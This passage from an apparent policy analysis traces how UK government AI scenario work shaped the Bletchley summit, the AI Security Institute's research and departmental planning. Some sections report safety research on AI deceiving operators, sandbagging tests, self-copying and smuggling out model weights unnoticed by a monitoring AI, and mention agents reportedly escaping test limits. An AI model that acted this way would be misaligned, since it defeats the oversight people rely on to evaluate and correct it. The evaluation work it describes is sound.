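The published paper came out in time to influence only the discussions at Bletchley and perhaps the last changes to the joint declaration, but civil servants didn't have to wait for publication. In September the UK government said the summit's objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering", without naming whose evidence. GO-Science had been talking to experts for five months by then, so its early findings may well have been included. They are less likely to have prompted the summit, because Sunak announced it when the work was only about two months old.

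The summit also influenced the scenario work. GO-Science had to finish in time for the summit, and it took its definition of frontier AI from the government.

### The draft declaration

DSIT updated its page on the summit's scope as late as 31 October, but a leaked draft of the summit's joint statement shows that the organisers had chosen misuse and loss of control as risks to cover by the middle of the month. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted from a version dated 16 October, nine days before GO-Science published. That version already covered both risks and warned of "catastrophic" harm.

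The draft also called for "clear evaluation metrics" and tools for safety testing. GO-Science later published its paper, which said that agreed metrics for dangerous capabilities did not exist and would be helpful. The similarity between the paper and the final declaration therefore doesn't show that diplomats took up GO-Science's suggestion.

Any effect the paper had on the declaration after publication should show up in changes to the draft. The UK government published the final text, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed, as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It still refers to "catastrophic" harm. But it replaces the draft's statement that AI systems might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" with a milder reference to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which no longer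 suggests that an AI might seek power.

GO-Science's remark that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely could have encouraged this, but a simpler explanation is that China, the United States and the EU all had to accept the same sentence. None of the new wording recognisably comes from GO-Science.

### Eight categories of risk and two priorities

GO-Science had sorted future risks into eight categories without ranking them. The summit treated them very unequally:

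| GO-Science's category | Scope document | At the summit |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities for malicious people | Main focus | Round table 1; declaration |
| Wrong use without bad intent | Not listed | No session of its own |
| Poor performance, such as biased decisions | Bias left to other forums | Round table 4; declaration, briefly |
| AI systems interacting with each other | Not listed | Touched on in round table 2 |
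| Harm through society, politics and the economy | Left to other forums | Round table 4; declaration, on disinformation |
| Loss of human control | Main focus | Round table 3; declaration |
| Overreliance | Not listed | Mentioned in round table 3 |
| Public concern that prevents benefits | Not listed | Declaration mentions public trust |

The overlap on misuse and loss of control is weak evidence of influence, because almost any list of risks from advanced AI would include both. GO-Science's list is more distinctive for including overreliance, interactions between AI systems, and public concern, but these received little attention. DSIT described a loss of trust in AI as "the overarching risk" in its discussion paper for the summit, but no round table focused on it.

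Round table 2 dealt with sudden leaps in capability. These are not one of the eight categories, though GO-Science had written a lot about how hard AI is to predict. GO-Science had also said that neglecting clear near-term risks in favour of unpredictable future ones was inefficient. If the organisers had followed its paper closely, they would probably have chosen a wider scope.

### Twenty words from GO-Science

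The strongest trace of the paper is in the summary of round table 3, on loss of control, which the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo chaired. The summary appears in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's collection of round-table summaries, and repeats GO-Science's statement that nobody could yet rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". It shares twenty consecutive words with GO-Science's executive summary, so whoever drafted the round-table summary must have used the paper or a text based on it.

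However, the round-table summary uses GO-Science's sentence about missing evidence in an argument for a drastic policy, whereas GO-Science had proposed no policies. GO-Science had also immediately added that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely, while the summary calls the question "an active discussion among AI researchers". The summary does include other reassurances, for example that current models pose no existential risk and that it is unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that largely escapes human control. But it then suggests that governments might impose restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause".

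The British government published the summaries after discussing them with the chairs. The repeated sentence is therefore poor evidence that the paper persuaded foreign delegates, since British officials may only have reused a British text. The summaries also contained no commitments.

Dame Angela McLean, who leads GO-Science, chaired round table 8, on what scientists should do. In her summary, she called AI safety a "sociotechnical challenge", a view also found in GO-Science's earlier paper, and asked for off switches that nobody can remove. She could have brought GO-Science's findings into the discussion directly. But as the government's chief scientist, she would have been an obvious choice to chair this session even if GO-Science had not written a paper.

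The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) cites DSIT's discussion paper, which included GO-Science's paper as an annex, as a first step towards a shared understanding of the risks. It also reports that participants welcomed the work of the OECD's expert group on AI futures. That group had only begun its first survey in August and had no scenarios yet, so participants were welcoming its plans more than its results. Neither the declaration nor the round-table summaries mention any of GO-Science's five scenarios.

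### The Prime Minister's speech and the newspapers

Sunak (2023) gave *Prime Minister's speech on AI* the day after the paper's publication date. He called the release of the government's risk analysis "highly unusual" and its contents a "stark warning". He listed weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks and fraud first and loss of control last, among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and told people not to lose sleep over it. This is close to GO-Science's position, but he did not mention the scenarios, and on extinction he quoted the statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed earlier that year.

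Sunak argued that leaders had to take these risks seriously because so many of the biggest developers warned of them. GO-Science had advised caution about the same companies' predictions of imminent AGI, since they had a commercial interest in making them. A company has a less obvious motive for calling its own product dangerous, but Sunak still relied more on the developers' authority than on that of his own scientists.

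The most alarming headlines came from the speech as well. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) and LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) both led with the experts' statement that Sunak had quoted. City AM did use GO-Science's sentence about existential risk and described several of the scenarios, including the hopeful idea of a shorter working week, but it presented much of this as things that researchers "warn" could happen. Its readers would have struggled to tell that officials had written the scenarios to test plans, not because they expected them to come true.

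### Who else could have set the agenda?

The main rival explanation is that the agenda came from the Prime Minister's office, the AI developers and the Frontier AI Taskforce, a £100 million government team under the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. The dates support this explanation. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak discussed "joint action" on safety with the chief executives of three AI developers on 24 May, two weeks before he announced the summit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised the plan in the government's announcement.

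Matt Clifford, one of two representatives Sunak appointed to prepare the summit, later described its background to a UK parliamentary committee, including the Prime Minister's decision to hold it, the extraordinary investment in AI and the powerful systems that people could already use. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government also saw the summit as a personal project and suspected that Sunak had "one eye on his legacy".

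The Taskforce was due to speak in the summit's opening session, and Hogarth (2023) promised to present its research programme on the first day. Byline Times (2023) was concerned about the Taskforce's connections to the industry and to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. It cited Paul Christiano, a Taskforce member who had worked at OpenAI and whose research centre was one of the government's partners for the summit. Such connections show that people with these views had access to the government, but not what they advised or whether their advice had any influence.

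GO-Science had some ties to this network. Google DeepMind staff had helped with its paper, and Christiano was on the panel that reviewed DSIT's discussion paper. Some of the developers' ideas may have reached the summit through government scientists, but the companies didn't need that route, since their chief executives could talk to the Prime Minister.

On the published evidence, the summit would probably have had the same scope, topics and declaration if GO-Science had written nothing, although one round-table summary would have read differently. Internal minutes or dated drafts could change this assessment, for example if they showed that GO-Science's early findings persuaded DSIT to concentrate on loss of control.

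### Was the focus too narrow?

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that critics objected to the summit's scope within days or weeks of its publication. According to PoliticsHome, the advisory firm Global Counsel found that political, business and academic figures strongly criticised the attention to frontier AI and existential risk at the expense of near-term problems such as bias. Computer Weekly reported that trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it left out workers and gave so much space to big technology companies.

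The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point in London on the first day. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes her asking about an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?"

DSIT replied that it was not playing down bias, misinformation or job losses. It thought national governments and existing bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were better placed to deal with them, and it did not want the summit to duplicate their work. Clifford defended the guest list of about 100 on similar grounds. According to Tech Monitor, he said the event would focus on the companies building the highest-risk models, and that discussions would continue afterwards.

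A two-day meeting needs limits, and few other forums were discussing loss of control. But Frank lists nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. DSIT's answer was less helpful to them because they had no seat in several of the forums that were supposed to handle the other risks. They could still raise those risks at the UN.

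The organisers did make some room for wider concerns. Their programme of 16 October, three weeks after the scope document, included a round table on elections, bias, crime and inequality. They may have added it as a concession to the critics or planned it all along. The round table's participants borrowed the summit's language to conclude that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

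DSIT also counted 24 events held before the summit for people not attending it. It reported that participants broadly agreed with the choice of frontier risks but also raised deepfakes, fraud, jobs and discrimination. They wanted a clearer, evidence-based picture of the risks and thought Britain could lead an assessment of the evidence from around the world.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The later summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. GO-Science published its full report on the first scenarios in April 2025, after Seoul and Paris, and its new set in June 2026, after New Delhi. The full report was ready in January 2024, so British officials could have used it privately, but foreign delegates at Seoul and Paris could have read only the short versions of the scenarios in the October 2023 paper. It is unclear whether any of them did,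 and the paper's small role at Bletchley gives no reason to assume so.

The International AI Safety Report is a more promising route for scenarios. Britain had proposed an annual "state of the science" report before the Bletchley summit, and according to Milligan and Deutsch, its writers were to summarise existing research rather than produce their own. Countries at the summit supported the idea, and the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the report. Because the writers draw on other people's work, a scenario paper can reach governments through the report even if no minister has read the paper.

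The OECD states that the scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues "contributed empirical foresight" to the 2026 edition's safety assessment. This is the most direct claim of influence on the summit process by any of the scenario projects, and it is believable because the two teams had close links. But the OECD is describing its own work, and it doesn't specify which scenarios the writers used or what they changed as a result. "Empirical" is also an odd word for stories about 2030, though it may refer to the measurements and trends behind them.

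It is harder to know whether the 2026 assessment would have been different without the OECD. Ideas could move in both directions between the two teams, and Bengio's writers could get much of the same evidence from the original researchers. Even if the OECD's work did change the assessment, that would prove the scenarios affected a summit only if governments also agreed to something in New Delhi because of what the assessment contained.

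## Did it shape the UK's AI institute or departmental policy?

In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 26 October 2023. That was one day after GO-Science published its first paper on frontier AI, which is too soon for the published paper to have inspired a new institution, though officials in DSIT may have read drafts. It is more useful to ask what AISI would have worked on without GO-Science, and there is fairly good evidence on this because the institute grew out of an existing team.

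That team was the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its researchers became the core of AISI, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that AISI would continue the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while DSIT kept the Taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services.

### What AISI inherited

The founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A foresight unit could have the same mission, but AISI tests whether a particular model can deceive people, while GO-Science imagines what a deceptive AI system might do to a country. In her foreword, Donelan hoped the institute would make the debate less "speculative and philosophical".

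AISI's first evaluations were to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model helps people carry out cyber-attacks, make weapons or spread disinformation.
- **Societal impacts:** bias, manipulation, loss of privacy and effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how easily attackers can get round a model's safeguards.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

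AISI would not regulate companies, certify any system as safe or decide whether a model could go on sale. DSIT cited its own October discussion paper on the risks, but not GO-Science's annex to it or any of the five scenarios.

The Taskforce had been working on most of these subjects before GO-Science published anything. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral body had to evaluate models because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Its partners already included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep going without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, would study cyber risks, and the Collective Intelligence Project would help design social evaluations. By 30 October, the Taskforce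 had 11 partner organisations, whose work covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour.

The overlap between AISI and GO-Science is therefore mostly consistent with both having listened to the same people. The director of GCHQ sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and GCHQ officials also helped GO-Science. When GO-Science suggested that future models might tell testing from real use, it cited earlier research that the Taskforce's specialists could have read independently.

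### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) gave the same reason for the name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later.

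At least one part of the institute's work changed. In 2023, AISI was supposed to test for biased outputs, among other things, but the announcement said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle still said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start.

GO-Science's first scenario report named reducing bias as one of three low-regret areas. The government removed bias from AISI's priorities, then published the report ten weeks later with the recommendation still in it. Other public bodies can work on bias, so the government did not necessarily reject the recommendation, but the scenarios seem to have had little influence on ministers' decision about AISI's purpose.

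Loss of control remained a concern for the institute after it was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), although it was not among the examples in the announcement. AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the kinds of projects it wants to fund to reduce the risks from misaligned systems. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* includes losing control of highly intelligent systems among the risks for which AISI thinks protective measures are falling further behind.

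### The research agenda of 2025

The fullest account of AISI's priorities is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which came out on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). All four of the themes from GO-Science's first scenario work that matter most to AISI appear in it:

| GO-Science's theme | Taskforce, autumn 2023 | AISI, November 2023 | AISI, May 2025 |
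|---|---|---|---|
| General systems are hard to evaluate | Building evaluations with partners | Evaluation is a core function | Research on better measurement and on bringing out a model's full abilities |
| Models may deceive their testers | Partners work on deceptive behaviour | Tests of whether models can deceive operators | Tests for deliberate underperformance |
| People may misuse open models | Not in the September report | Open-source systems in scope | Research on making open-weight models harder to misuse |
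| Humans may lose control | Tests of whether models can copy themselves | One of four evaluation areas | A team on autonomous systems |

By 2025 AISI's work on deception included plans to look for three versions of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The model might misbehave so rarely that a short test is unlikely to catch it, wait until the date suggests that testing is over, or recognise the test and hide what it can do. GO-Science gave the fictional evaluators in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge the same worry, but AISI had turned it into experiments.

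For loss of control, AISI built 50 tasks that cover the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI noticing.

The Taskforce's September report doesn't discuss open models or deception by AI. The Taskforce's partners were working on deceptive behaviour by 30 October, so soon after GO-Science's paper that it is unlikely to have prompted the work. GO-Science could have had more influence on how AISI treated open models, but the founding document covers them only briefly, and people were already arguing publicly about whether companies should release powerful models. AISI's later reasons for its approach to open models are technical: once people can download a model, they can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

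A better candidate is the "societal resilience" research strand that AISI added in its 2025 agenda. It covers overreliance on AI, instability from interactions between AI agents, and economic damage from labour market changes. GO-Science had listed overreliance and interactions between AI systems as separate categories of risk in 2023, and neither was among AISI's original priorities. The full scenario report came out only eight days before the agenda, too late to have prompted the addition, but the 2023 paper had been public for eighteen months.

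Even here, the only evidence is that AISI's subjects resemble GO-Science's. AISI says it chooses risks according to how severe they are, whether they threaten national security and how much the most advanced AI makes them worse. It could have used those criteria to choose the same subjects without GO-Science's help.

The word "scenario" doesn't help trace influence either, because AISI's cyber team uses "risk scenario" to mean a way AI could cause one kind of serious harm, whereas GO-Science's scenarios describe whole societies. For its work on loss of control, AISI borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

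### AISI's part in the 2026 scenarios

By 2026 there is much clearer evidence that AISI influenced the scenario work than the reverse. The Government Office for Science named an AISI official, Luke Cargan, in the project team for the new scenarios, and AISI took part in the workshops.

GO-Science also used AISI's research as evidence. It cites an AISI paper on how AI might speed up its own development, the process that starts Take-Off. It also uses AISI's study of more than 1,000 public tools that connect models to other software to show that people are giving AI more freedom to act. AISI sorted the tools into five levels of autonomy and found that new finance tools increasingly let an AI system move assets or make trades, rather than only read and analyse data.

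This collaboration probably improved the scenarios, since AISI tests models that most officials never see. But if AISI used Take-Off to decide what to study next, it would be relying partly on its own earlier opinion. Any later resemblance between AISI's priorities and GO-Science's scenarios will therefore be weak evidence that the scenarios influenced AISI.

### Three ways to use a scenario

Departments are the main intended users. GO-Science recommended three exercises in both reports: stress-testing, backcasting and testing against shocks. Suppose a department plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI, mostly for other office jobs.

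In a **stress test**, officials put the plan into each of the 2026 scenarios and ask what would help it, what would get in its way and who would lose out:

- **Slow Burn:** Employers mainly cut junior roles or stop hiring for them. Many of the young people affected never had a job to lose, so they don't qualify.
- **Open Frontier:** Most people who lose their jobs find new ones, often at much lower pay. Retraining could help some of them, but there are few well-paid new roles.
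- **Augmented Growth:** The plan works well, because companies need many people to direct and check AI systems.
- **Transformation Economy:** Only half of those who lose their jobs find another. Courses for office work lead nowhere, and tax revenue falls just as more people apply.
- **Take-Off:** AI is better than experts at almost all mental work, so the most useful courses are for jobs that need manual skill or human contact.

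Officials then look for changes that would help in several scenarios. In this case, they might admit young people who have never had a job and add courses in care and construction. They also separate what the department can do now from what depends on colleges or employers.

**Backcasting** starts from the result officials want. They might decide that by 2030 most people who lose a job to AI should find another within six months. For that to happen, colleges would need the right courses by 2029 and the teachers by 2028, and the department would need to know by 2027 which jobs were disappearing. For each step, officials note whether the UK controls it, can influence it or can do neither. This produces a plan with dates, but the plan could still fail if the world develops differently, so it makes sense to stress-test it.

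The third exercise tests the plan against a **shock**. GO-Science distinguishes three kinds: a policy unexpectedly fails, a trend unexpectedly stops, or something unforeseen happens. In this example, employers might automate the new jobs while people were still on the course. Officials would ask which scenarios this made more likely and what they could prepare, such as shorter courses that people can combine.

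In all three exercises, officials judge how a policy would perform in a scenario such as Take-Off, and they may have written that policy themselves. A team that wants its plan to pass can usually find a reason why it would. GO-Science suggests asking how people elsewhere, including citizens and service providers, would read the scenarios. Inviting some of them to the workshop would be a stronger safeguard.

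### What the health department did

GO-Science's detailed example of a department using the scenarios is the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), whose staff supplied the account. They wanted to test current health and social care strategies, find where these might fail and identify actions that would work in several futures.

They assumed high AI capability and adapted four of the other uncertainties to their own field. Access came to mean whether the health system has the infrastructure to use AI on a large scale, and security whether the rules can manage risks without making the UK less competitive. Adoption covered how deeply the system uses AI and whether it becomes locked into one supplier's platform. Cooperation became largely a choice between building AI in Britain and buying it from abroad.

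DHSC kept the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios and extended each further into the future. Officials examined all three from the same angles, including patient experience, the workforce and fairness. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, asking whether the scenarios were credible and complete and what each might mean for health and care. They removed names from the transcripts, sorted the answers by theme and revised the scenarios.

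The interviews are the best part. A clinician can point out that a story about AI diagnosis leaves out the person who has to explain the result to the patient, an omission that a general AI workshop might miss. Asking the same questions about every scenario also makes the results easier to compare.

The choice of scenarios is harder to defend. DHSC treated adoption as uncertain, but the three scenarios it kept all score 4 or 5 for adoption. In the two it dropped, the public's attitude discourages some uses of AI in healthcare. A health service could easily have excellent AI that patients distrust or that hospitals can't fit into their work. DHSC could have examined this possibility by combining the capability of Augmented Growth with the cautious users of Slow Burn.

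DHSC's redefinition of security also left out the main danger in Take-Off, which is deceptive AI. Asking whether regulation harms competitiveness doesn't lead officials to consider what a hospital would do if it could no longer trust its software. They may have discussed this anyway, since they kept Take-Off, but their framework didn't require it.

DHSC does not list labour displacement as an uncertainty, although GO-Science had just given it a separate axis. Officials did examine each scenario from several angles, including the workforce, so they probably considered jobs, but as a consequence of AI rather than as something that could vary independently.

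The account ends with the revised scenarios and includes no policy, budget or hiring plan that DHSC changed as a result. The exercise may still lead to such a change, but so far it is stronger evidence that DHSC used the scenarios than that they influenced its decisions.

### How widely have departments used them?

GO-Science wrote in June 2026 that departments had used its first scenarios "widely across government" and that the scenarios were "in regular demand". If this is true, they have been far more useful to UK departments than they were at Bletchley. But GO-Science is describing its own product, and it doesn't say how many teams used the scenarios or which policies those teams tested.

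The health example supports this claim less well than it seems to, because GO-Science was writing about the 2023 scenarios and DHSC's three scenarios come from the 2026 set. DHSC must have had the 2026 set before publication, which suggests the two worked closely together, but this doesn't show how departments used the 2023 set.

Thirteen public bodies, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to workshops for the new scenarios. Their attendance shows that they were interested, but not that they changed anything as a result. Press coverage adds little, since the Global Government Forum article on the scenarios is based on GO-Science's own report.

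Better evidence would come from someone with no stake in the scenarios, such as an auditor, or from a department that published a plan along with the weaknesses it had found by testing it. Ministers' statements to Parliament are another possible source, because ministers have to explain their policies there. When Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told the Commons in May 2026 how the government was making AI development responsible, he named AISI, a larger industry for checking AI systems, and regulation at the point of use. Answering a Lords question about superintelligent AI in December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra began with the "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI. GO-Science would agree, but so would almost everyone else who has studied the subject, so her answer is weak evidence that the scenarios influenced policy.

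Members of Parliament have their own reasons for asking about AI, and a reported incident gets a committee's attention more quickly than a scenario set in 2030. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter to Narayan, starts with reports that several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July.

A few parliamentary exchanges can't prove that departments ignored the scenarios. Ministers rarely describe how their officials work, and stress tests usually take place in internal workshops. If a test persuades a team to drop a bad idea, there may be nothing to publish. The scenarios quite possibly helped many teams this way, but outsiders have to rely on GO-Science's account.

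GO-Science said in 2026 that it was unsure how automation would affect productivity and growth, and that the government's Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute were working on more detailed analysis. If these bodies publish models based on the five scenarios, readers will be able to see which assumptions they kept and whether the results affected policy.

### The long wait for the first report

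The full report on the first scenarios is dated January 2024, but DSIT did not publish it until 28 April 2025, about fifteen months later. DSIT's website notes the change as "Added AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)" and gives no reason for it. GO-Science mentioned the 2025 publication date in its 2026 report but did not explain it either. The July 2024 general election and the change of government may have caused some of the delay, but that is a guess.

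The Government Office for Science wrote the report for outside experts on AI policy as well as officials, and thought that businesses and local authorities might find it helpful. Until April 2025 these outside readers had only the short versions of the scenarios in the October 2023 paper. They lacked the full stories, most of the evidence behind the uncertainties and the results of the public workshops. A council that wanted to test its plans against the scenarios would have had to invent most of the details.

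The report also became dated during the delay. By April 2025, AI had already advanced beyond parts of the AI Disappoints scenario. In *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker noted that some of the evidence might be out of date. Anyone first reading the scenarios in 2025 had to work out which parts still applied.

GO-Science replaced the scenario set in June 2026, so the public had the full version for less than fourteen months. Officials who received it in January 2024 would have had it for twenty-nine months. During the first half of that period, a company or charity could not have known the full details of the scenarios officials might be using to test a policy that affected it.

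The delay also kept outside experts from criticising the scenarios. In its October 2023 paper, the UK government had said it hoped readers would "challenge our conclusions". With earlier publication, experts could have noticed during 2024 that AI was already advancing beyond the slowest scenario, and departments could have adjusted their tests. GO-Science moved much faster with the second set. Officials were still checking its references less than four weeks before publication.
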